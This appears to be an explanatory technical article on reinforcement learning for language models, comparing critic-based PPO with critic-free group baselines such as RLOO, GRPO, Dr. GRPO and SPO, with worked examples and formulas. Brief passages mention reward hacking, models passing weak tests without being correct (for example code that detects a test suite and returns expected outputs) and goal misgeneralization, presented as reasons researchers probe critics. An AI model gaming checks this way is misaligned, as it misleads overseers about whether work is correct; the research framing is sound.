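# Reinforcement learning for language models without a critic, and how to estimate value when none was trained

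## Value estimates, critics and the reasons for reading them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. Developers apply this to large language models late in training, after the models have learned to write by predicting text. For several years, they usually trained a second network alongside the language model. This network, called the critic, learned to predict how much reward the model was about to earn. Most reasoning models with published training methods are now trained without a critic. This saves developers from training a second network, but it also deprives researchers of a single number they could read as a running estimate of how well an answer is going.

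### Policy, reward, value and advantage

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The prompt and the answer so far are together called the prefix. Given a prefix, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given state.

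Suppose the prompt is a maths problem, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model attempts the problem eight times. The attempts differ because the sampling is random, and three of them end in the right answer. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375.

That average estimates the prompt's value, which is the average reward the current policy would earn if it continued from the prompt. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines value as the expected sum of all future rewards. When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, this expectation is the probability of success. An estimate from eight samples is imprecise (the standard error here is about 0.17), so a second batch of eight could easily contain two correct answers or five.

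Value depends on the policy as well as the problem. The same prompt has a different value after more training, because the model that continues from it has changed. Prefixes also have values. If one attempt opens by setting up the right equation, and the policy would succeed from that point three times in four, the value of that prefix is 0.75. If another attempt drops a minus sign in its second line, the value there is close to zero unless the model tends to catch such mistakes. Value can therefore rise and fall throughout an answer, even though the reward arrives only at the end.

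An advantage measures how much better something turned out than the value beforehand. Each correct attempt in the example has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and each wrong one has −0.375. The opening step that set up the equation has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, whatever happened later in that attempt. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the definition as

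$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in that state.

Advantages matter because they weight the training update. The standard estimate of the direction in which to move the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives the token it chose, and the hat on $\hat A_t$ marks an estimate. A positive advantage makes that token more likely after that prefix, and a negative one makes it less likely.

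Using the raw reward in place of the advantage would give the same update on average. Subtracting a baseline, meaning any number fixed before the model picks its token, does not change the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one and the baseline's effects cancel. But a good baseline makes the update less noisy. If the checker gave a reward of 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one, then without a baseline every sampled answer would get a huge push upwards, and the difference between right and wrong would be obscured by chance variation in which answers the model sampled. Value is a good baseline because subtracting it reduces this noise, and an algorithm needs some way of estimating it.

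### Where the reward comes from

The checking program in the example gives what the field calls a verifiable reward. Earlier work on language models mostly relied on human judgement instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They showed people between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a finished answer and outputs a score. For each pair of answers in a ranking, the training loss is

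$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right),$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, which the loss treats as the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. The language model then trained against these scores, with a penalty at each token for drifting too far from the model it started as.

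A critic, like a reward model, is a network that outputs one number for a piece of text, but it predicts the reward that the reward model will supply, and does so from every prefix, before the answer is complete. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started the critic from a copy of the reward model. They kept their reward models at 6 billion parameters, for a policy of up to 175 billion, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable, which made it a poorer starting point for the critic.

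A reward model's scores have no natural zero. The loss above depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. A value of 0.375 on that scale means little on its own. With a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0, the same value is a probability of success, and anyone with the model and the checker can test it by having the model finish the prefix many times and counting the successes. Verifiable rewards are therefore much better suited to judging whether a value estimate is accurate.

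*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented set of models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Its recipe kept most of the earlier pipeline but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. The method suits mathematics, programming tasks with test suites, and formal proofs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the absence of reward-model error as the method's main advantage, but notes that a model can still find answers that pass the check without being correct, for example by exploiting weak tests. A value estimate has the same limitation, because it predicts whether an answer will pass the check, and predicts correctness only as far as the check captures it.

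Training of this kind produces reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought before giving a final answer. In a typical format, which *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) uses for problems that combine text and images, the model writes its reasoning between two markers and puts its answer in a box. A program then compares the boxed answer with the known solution. The reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, but the program returns a single result for all of them. Working out which tokens contributed to a right or wrong answer is called the credit assignment problem, and critics are one way to address it.

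### How a critic turns one reward into many advantages

A critic estimates the value of a prefix. It may be a separate network or a value head, which is a small extra output layer on the policy network. Training minimizes the squared error $(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$ between the critic's output and a target, which in the simplest case is the reward the finished answer received. Predicting the average outcome minimizes squared error, so for the maths problem above, with its three 1s and five 0s, the critic's best output is 0.375. Past the first few tokens, though, almost every prefix is unique, so the critic sees only one outcome for each and must generalize from similar prefixes.

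Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm that usually trains a critic beside a language model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it for simulated robots and video games. In its language-model form one round goes as follows. The policy writes a batch of answers, the checker or reward model scores them, and the critic outputs a value for every prefix in every answer. From rewards and values the algorithm computes an advantage for every token. It then updates the policy several times on the same batch, and updates the critic as well. Repeated updates on old samples can push a policy too far, so PPO works with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's new probability and its old one, and maximizes

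$$\begin{cases} \hat A_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t \ge 0, \\ \hat A_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20 percent. Researchers call this limit clipping.

The step that matters most here is the computation of $\hat A_t$. PPO normally uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction across a single action, plus any reward received on the way:

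$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The advantage is then a weighted sum of this change and all the later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards; we set it to 1 for now. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum extends.

At $\lambda = 0$ only the first term remains. The algorithm scores a token entirely by the critic's output one token later, and the observed reward enters directly only at the last token. Using the critic's later predictions in place of the observed reward is called bootstrapping, and $\lambda = 0$ is full bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed reward minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline and there is no bootstrapping. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ blend the two.

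A made-up example shows the difference. A model reaches a correct answer in four steps, each treated as one action. It makes a mistake in step 2 and corrects it in step 3.

| Step | Critic before | Critic after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.50 | +0.125 | +0.163 | +0.625 |
| 2 (slip) | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.250 | +0.075 | +0.500 |
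| 3 (repair) | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.550 | +0.650 | +0.750 |
| 4 | 0.80 | reward of 1 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.200 |

Full bootstrapping (λ = 0) gives the slip a negative advantage immediately, while no bootstrapping (λ = 1) gives it a large positive one because the final answer was correct. Individual λ = 1 estimates are very noisy, but over many attempts with the same slip they would average −0.25, provided the policy succeeds one time in four after it, as the critic's value of 0.25 implies. The λ = 0 estimates are less noisy but can be consistently wrong. If the critic misjudged step 2 and the supposed slip was a clever shortcut, the update penalizes a good move every time.

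The choice of λ trades variance against bias, and Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous because more samples don't remove it. Without discounting, λ = 1 gives an unbiased update however bad the critic is. Any lower setting depends on the critic being accurate, and this dependence grows quickly with the length of the answer. At λ = 0.95, a prediction error a hundred tokens later counts for about 0.6 percent of its size. The critic can also be trained partly on its own later predictions. In Murphy's pseudocode for PPO, this happens whenever λ is below 1, because the GAE routine computes the critic's targets as well as the advantages.

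### Why anyone would read a critic

Besides using critics to reduce noise, researchers had a reason to study what critics have learned. Training a model on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue what the reward was meant to measure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, because they learned to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. Their behaviour in the training setting cannot reveal the problem, since both goals lead to the same actions there. Researchers would therefore like to look inside the network to see what it treats as good.

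Researchers have to work out what most numbers inside a network stand for, but they know what the critic's output means because training pushes it towards the reward at every step. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used this to study an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for collecting a coin at the end of the level. The critic's output there amounts to the chance of finishing the level, discounted for time, and the paper traced which objects on the screen raised it ("good news") or lowered it ("bad news"). Langosco and colleagues used the critic more directly as evidence about goals, comparing its output on scenes with and without the coin.

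The same approach works for text. A researcher can take a half-written program, add a line that detects the test suite and returns the expected outputs, and see whether the critic's value rises. If it does, the critic predicts more reward from cheating. It is harder to tell whether the policy is aiming to cheat, because the policy chooses the tokens, and Langosco and colleagues found that what the critic values can differ from what the policy pursues. Critics also make errors, and because a value predicts how well this particular policy will do, a low one may mean only that the model is bad at the task.

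When the reward is verifiable, developers can easily do without a critic. Murphy points out that an episode in standard reasoning benchmarks effectively has one state, the question, and one action, the whole answer. On that view, only the prompt needs a baseline, and the average reward of several answers to it is enough. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses such a group-mean baseline, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, reports that most systems trained on verifiable rewards have adopted it. In the example, the algorithm would use the figure 0.375 for one update and then discard it. No part of the finished model has learned to output a value for the prompt, or for a prefix that ends partway through an answer.

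Without a trained critic, some information about value may still be recoverable by sampling more answers, training a new predictor on the finished model, or using the model's own activations and token probabilities. Any number obtained this way, or from a critic, can be called a value readout. The questions here are what value readouts can show about a model trained without a critic, and how much a critic's output showed even when there was one.

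## Using the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline

RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO train a language model without a critic by sampling several answers to each prompt and building the baseline from their average reward. Their formulas differ by only a few terms, and one worked example is enough to compare them. All three use the result from the previous section that subtracting a suitable baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The full proof shows which baselines qualify.

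### Why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Methods without a critic usually treat the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. Write $\mathbb{E}_y$ for the average over the answers that the policy samples. The gradient of the expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; R(x,y)\right],$$

and the method that estimates it from sampled answers is REINFORCE, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, credit to Williams (1992). Replacing $R(x,y)$ with $R(x,y) - b(x)$ takes away one extra term. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, that term is

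$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probability of sampling each answer cancels against the denominator. This leaves the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to 1. The policy cannot make every answer more likely at once, so an update that weights all answers equally is zero on average.

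*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof one token at a time. In this version, the baseline may depend on the prompt and the tokens already written, but not on the next token, so a critic's value for a prefix is also a valid baseline.

The proof pulls $b$ out of the sum over answers, and this step fails if $b$ changes with $y$. If the baseline is the answer's own reward, for example, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. But $b$ need not be a fixed number. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) states that the baseline may use anything that is independent of the sampled answer given the prompt. The reward of a second answer, sampled separately for the same prompt, meets that condition.

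### Why the prompt's value is close to the best choice

All valid baselines give the same update on average, so the only reason to prefer one is noise. Write $s$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The baseline with the lowest total variance minimizes $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\,\|s\|^2]$, and setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\|s\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2\right]}.$$

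$b^*$ is a weighted average of the reward in which answers with larger gradients count for more. If the size of the gradient is uncorrelated with the reward among answers to the same prompt, the weights make no difference and $b^*$ is the plain average reward, which is the prompt's value. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* and cite Greensmith and colleagues (2004) for the result.

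They cite the success of algorithms that use value as the baseline, but this is weak evidence for the assumption because it shows that value works well, not that it is optimal. The assumption may also fail because longer answers contribute more terms to $s$, and wrong answers are often longer. Liu and colleagues found that the wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, averaged about 8,200 characters on a set of maths questions, against about 5,000 for correct ones. This doesn't refute the assumption, which concerns answers to a single question, because harder questions may account for much of the gap. Still, at least one method, OPO, weights rewards by answer length when it computes the baseline, as Xu and Ding (2025) describe in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*.

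Under the assumption, it is easy to work out what a baseline is worth. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a true value of $V$, the noise is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)^2\right] = V(1-V) + (V-b)^2.$$

For a prompt with a value of 0.375, this comes to 0.375 without a baseline and 0.234 with the exact value as the baseline. For a prompt that the policy solves 95 percent of the time, it falls from 0.95 to 0.0475, a twentyfold difference. The second term also shows that the baseline doesn't have to be precise. For the first prompt, averaging eight separate answers gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.17, which raises the noise by only one eighth. A rough estimate of value is therefore good enough for training, even when it is too imprecise to be informative about the prompt itself.

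### RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the same eight answers

Ahmadian and colleagues describe a very cheap baseline, also from Williams, which is the average of all rewards so far in training. It is the same for every prompt, so it cannot distinguish a hard problem from an easy one. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, which they credit to Kool and colleagues (2019), uses a group of answers to one prompt instead. It samples $G$ answers and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline:

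$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

In the maths problem from the previous section, three of the eight answers are correct. For a correct answer, two of the other seven are correct, so the baseline is 2/7 ≈ 0.286 and the advantage is 1 − 0.286 = +0.714. For a wrong answer, three of the other seven are correct, so the baseline is 3/7 ≈ 0.429 and the advantage is 0 − 0.429 = −0.429. Each answer's baseline excludes its own reward, so the proof above applies without correction.

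Ahmadian and colleagues used RLOO with reward models trained on human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a model for mathematics, introduced GRPO, also with a reward model. The report gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to memory use and computation. It is also hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token, because normally only the last token receives a reward. The report adds that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

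One round of GRPO begins with the current policy writing a group of answers to each question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), which the reward model scores. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, $\bar R$, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_R$:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Every token in the answer receives this number as its advantage. The policy trains on PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens in each answer, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In the example, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} = 0.484$. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or about +1.29, and a wrong one gets −0.375/0.484, or about −0.77.

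Liu and colleagues argue that the policy gradient theorem does not justify dividing by the standard deviation or by the answer's length. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions and uses only the reward minus the group mean. With a group mean of 0.375, this gives +0.625 for a correct answer and −0.375 for a wrong one.

| Method | Baseline for a correct answer | Baseline for a wrong answer | Divisor | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
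| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | 0.286 | 0.429 | none | +0.714 | −0.429 |
| GRPO | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.375 | 0.375 | none | +0.625 | −0.375 |

RLOO's advantages are exactly 8/7 of Dr. GRPO's. This holds for any group, as a line of algebra shows. With $S$ for the sum of all the rewards,

$$R_i - \frac{S - R_i}{G-1} = \frac{G R_i - S}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(R_i - \frac{S}{G}\right).$$

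Dr. GRPO's baseline includes the answer's own reward, which breaks the independence condition. By the identity, the only effect is to shrink the expected update, to 7/8 of its proper size in a group of eight. The direction is still right, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes RLOO as exactly unbiased because its baseline leaves out the answer's own reward. It notes that, in practice, GRPO-style training differs from RLOO mainly in the clipping and in where the drift penalty enters.

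Dividing by length has a more visible effect. Suppose two wrong answers have the same advantage, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 2,000. After the division, each token in the long answer receives a quarter of the penalty that each token in the short one does, which favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. This growth was much more limited with Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on the test sets were substantially shorter. They found the same division by length in the PPO code of five popular open-source projects, so the problem isn't specific to group baselines.

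### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. It doesn't change which answers the update favours within a group, because every advantage there is divided by the same number. In a group of eight answers scored 0 or 1, the standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when four are correct, and falls to 0.331 when only one or seven are.

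| Correct answers out of 8 | Dr. GRPO, correct / wrong | GRPO, correct / wrong | Sum of absolute advantages, Dr. GRPO | Sum of absolute advantages, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 1.75 | 5.29 |
| 3 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +1.29 / −0.77 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| 4 | +0.500 / −0.500 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 1.75 | 5.29 |

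*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided and very little to contested ones. This is true of the single answer that differs from the other seven, whose advantage of 2.65 is the largest in the table, but the evenly split group still has the larger total. Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the ratio of the even split's total to the 7–1 split's from 2.3 to 1.5. It also makes GRPO's advantages larger overall. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division shrinks them nearly threefold in a group of eight with one correct answer, and up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128, so a learning rate that suits one formula may not suit the other.

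For large groups, dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate, has exactly the same effect as training with RLOO to raise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Under this objective, raising one prompt's success rate from 1 to 6 percent counts nearly three times as much as raising another's from 50 to 55 percent. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the equivalence to earlier work and extends it to groups of finite size.

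Liu and colleagues call this weighting a difficulty bias, which is accurate if the aim is the highest average success rate. A developer who cares more about prompts the model almost never solves might want it, though it also favours prompts the model almost always solves. We can't tell from their experiments whether the weighting does harm, because they removed both divisions at once and the improvements they report concern length.

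Dividing by the standard deviation also makes it harder to recover values from the advantages. An advantage of +0.625 is a difference between two success rates, while +1.29 is a number of standard deviations, whose size varies between groups. If rewards are 1 or 0, the group mean $p$ can still be recovered from a correct answer's GRPO advantage $A$, since $p = 1/(1+A^2)$. For other rewards, one advantage isn't enough to recover the mean.

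### Comparing correct answers with wrong ones

Zhou and colleagues show that the same update can be written with no baseline in it at all. Leaving out the standard deviation, they prove that the update is an average over all pairs of answers in the group, in which each pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\right](R_i - R_j).$$

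Statisticians call this kind of average over all pairs in a sample a U-statistic. Eight answers make 28 pairs. In the example, 15 of them contain one correct and one wrong answer, and each pushes the correct answer up and the wrong one down with equal strength. Each correct answer appears in five of these 15 pairs and each wrong answer in three, which gives the same 5-to-3 ratio as RLOO's 0.714 and 0.429. The other 13 pairs contain answers with the same reward and contribute nothing.

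Zhou and colleagues then used the theory of U-statistics to compare group methods with an ideal algorithm, the oracle, whose baseline is each prompt's true value. They found that the mean squared error of a group method's update equals the oracle's, which shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/G^2$. They consider the 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath* enough to make the remainder negligible. If the gradient sizes satisfy the assumption discussed above, no baseline that depends only on the prompt can do better than the group average in the limit of large groups.

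The proof considers only baselines that depend on the prompt alone, so its oracle, unlike a critic, doesn't estimate the value of every prefix. The theorem therefore explains why a group mean can replace a critic's estimate for the prompt, but leaves open whether accurate values partway through an answer would train the model better. Answering that requires knowing how good real critics are and comparing training runs with and without them.

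### What the group mean shows about value

The group mean estimates the prompt's value from several sampled answers, and it is unbiased if the policy stays fixed while generating the group. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, so increasing the group from eight answers to 64 would reduce the error in the example from about 0.17 to about 0.06.

However, the estimate applies only to the prompt. Suppose one of the three correct answers contains the slip and repair from the previous section's example. GRPO gives the tokens of the slip and the tokens of the repair the same advantage, +1.29. As with λ = 1 in that example, the difference between them shows up only in the average over many attempts. Measuring that difference directly would require sampling new endings from the middle of the answer or scoring the steps some other way. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version in which a second kind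 of reward model, trained separately, scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that step onwards.

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.) This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a group of $G$ answers to a prompt with success rate $p$. With eight answers, the probability is 2 percent at $p = 0.375$ but 43 percent at $p = 0.9$. In a GRPO run by Xu and Ding, the share of answers in such groups rose from about 60 percent to over 80 percent during training. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, avoids these groups. As Xu and Ding describe it, DAPO keeps generating answers to a prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. This takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$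 answers on average, or about 10 at a success rate of 10 percent and about 100 at a success rate of 1 percent.

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group gives no training signal, but its average reward still estimates the prompt's value. If all eight answers in a group fail, the estimate is 0, though a policy that succeeds 30 percent of the time would produce such a group about once in 17. GRPO discards the estimate whether or not the group gives a training signal.

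### Keeping a running value for each prompt

Xu and Ding's method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), keeps the estimate. For every training prompt it stores two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act as running counts of successes and failures, and its value estimate is $\hat v = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The policy writes one answer to a prompt at a time. After an answer with reward $r$, the method updates the counts:

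$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1 - r).$$

The factor $\rho$ reduces the weight of old results in the tracker, because they came from an earlier policy. It equals $2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}$, where $D$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved since it last attempted the prompt and $D_{\text{half}}$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $D$ grows. Xu and Ding kept $\rho$ between 0.875 and 0.96, so the tracker's estimate is based on the equivalent of 8 to 25 answers. They started each prompt's counts with eight answers from the untrained policy.

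If three of those eight were correct, the tracker begins with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 5$, giving an estimated value of 0.375. If the next answer is correct, its advantage is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, computed before the update so that the baseline stays independent of the answer. With $\rho = 0.875$, the counts then become 3.625 and 4.375, and the estimated value rises to 0.453. SPO also rescales advantages, but it uses the mean and standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts, whereas GRPO scales each prompt separately. It also samples prompts more often when their estimated values are near one half.

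Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with access to a Python interpreter. Both methods used 2,048 answers per batch, with one answer to each of 2,048 prompts for SPO and eight answers to each of 256 prompts for GRPO. On five mathematics competitions, SPO scored 63.8 percent and GRPO 60.4 percent when the most common of 32 answers counted. The average accuracy of a single answer was almost the same, at 56.0 percent for SPO and 55.7 percent for GRPO, and GRPO was ahead on two of the five. Removing SPO's tracker lowered performance considerably, and starting it without the eight initial answers made early training unstable and the final result worse. Xu and Ding also claim a 4.35-fold speedup, because GRPO can't use a group until its slowest answer is finished, but that figure comes from a simulation, not a training run.

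At the end of such a run, the developer has a table with an approximate success rate for every training prompt. The rates are somewhat out of date, and new prompts have no entry. Value models trained to predict success rates aim to fill that gap. Choi and colleagues object that collecting initial answers for every prompt and every new model takes too much computation when the training set is large. A*-PO, a related method by Brantley and colleagues (2025), also estimates a value for each prompt before training, but never updates it. This is the value of the best policy that stays close to the starting model. Xu and Ding found that A*-PO did worse than SPO in a smaller comparison, and they suggest that learning to use tools had moved the policy too far from the starting model.

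### More answers per prompt or more prompts

A developer who generates a fixed number of answers per update has to divide them among prompts. With 2,048 answers, groups of eight cover 256 prompts and groups of 64 cover only 32. Larger groups give better baselines, but a small set of prompts may represent the training set poorly.

Choi and colleagues express the cost as a sum of two covariances. Let $N$ be the total number of answers and $G$ the number per prompt. Let $\Sigma_w$ be the covariance of the gradient among answers to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ the covariance of the average gradient from one prompt to another. Averaging $G$ answers to one prompt gives an estimate with covariance $\Sigma_b + \Sigma_w/G$, and averaging over $N/G$ prompts divides this by $N/G$:

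$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{G}{N}\,\Sigma_b.$$

The $\Sigma_w$ term depends only on the total number of answers. The $\Sigma_b$ term grows in proportion to the group size, so the gradient is least noisy with one answer to each of $N$ prompts. A test on OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, compared one answer per prompt with eight while holding the total fixed. Eight per prompt gave noisier gradients, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects than when they were all mathematics, as expected if gradients differ more between subjects.

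Both the formula and the experiment take the baseline as given. In the experiment it came from eight extra answers per prompt that didn't count towards the total. GRPO has to get its baseline from the same answers it trains on, and Zhou and colleagues include that cost. Their expression for the mean squared error has the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(aG + w + \frac{c}{G}\right),$$

where $a$ reflects differences between prompts, $w$ the randomness of the answers, and $c$ the noise in the group mean. The sum is smallest near $G = \sqrt{c/a}$, so the best group is neither very small nor very large. $N$ does not appear in that optimum, which fits their broader result that the best group size depends on the training data and the model's architecture but not on the training budget.

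If the baseline has no noise, the $c/G$ term disappears and the two analyses agree that one answer per prompt is best. But with only one answer, there are no others to average, and subtracting the answer's own reward leaves an advantage of zero. A developer who wants the wider variety of prompts that comes from sampling one answer each therefore needs a value estimate from another source, such as a table of past results, the policy's own activations (which Choi and colleagues use) or a trained critic.

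## Deciding whether to train a critic

With a trained critic, a developer can sample one answer per prompt and can give different parts of an answer different advantages. However, training a critic takes extra memory, computation and tuning. After 2024, most developers who publish their methods chose not to train one. Some have since returned to critics, mainly for long tasks. A large controlled comparison from 2026 helps explain why developers report good results both with and without critics.

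### How developers came to drop the critic

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 because training a critic is difficult and takes extra compute, and then used it for its reasoning models R1-Zero and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on those models, compares GRPO with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open PPO code, but nearly matched it at λ = 1.

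At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, so on this task a learned baseline was about as good as a group mean. The failure at 0.95 occurs because the weight of the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ with every token, so a thousand tokens before the end it is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The training signal for the early tokens of a long answer then comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions, even if those predictions are poor. A developer who ran PPO with its default settings could easily have concluded that critics don't work for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the narrower claim that GRPO gets similar results without the tuning or the second network.

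Much of the open work that followed refined GRPO. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DAPO as computing the loss over tokens instead of whole answers and raising the upper clipping limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists GRPO as the algorithm behind Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, Mini-R1 and DeepScaleR. The survey also lists VC-PPO, which keeps the critic. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open project, keeps it too.

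These reports cover only developers who publish their training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released full training recipes for their leading reasoning models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models were trained with critics.

### What a critic costs and what an attempt costs

A critic of the same size as the policy roughly doubles the memory that training needs. It adds less to the computation, because generating the attempts usually takes longer than learning from them. Generation takes up especially much of the time for agents, which work through a task over many turns by issuing commands and reading the results. *PEARL* (2026) measured a run that trained the open model Qwen3-8B to fix bugs in real software. Generating attempts took 81.8 percent of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs assigned to it as to training.

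Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, estimate a similar share, about 80 percent, for agents trained with GRPO. In their largest agent runs, GRPO needed 18 to 29 percent less GPU time than PPO for the same number of attempts and updates, which means the critic added 22 to 41 percent. A critic that halved the number of attempts would therefore bring total GPU time well below GRPO's. The saving is larger when an attempt also uses a sandboxed computer, paid tools or another model as a judge.

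GRPO also needs several attempts at each prompt, which isn't always possible. In live use, for example, a user normally gives feedback on one answer.

### Repairing PPO for long answers

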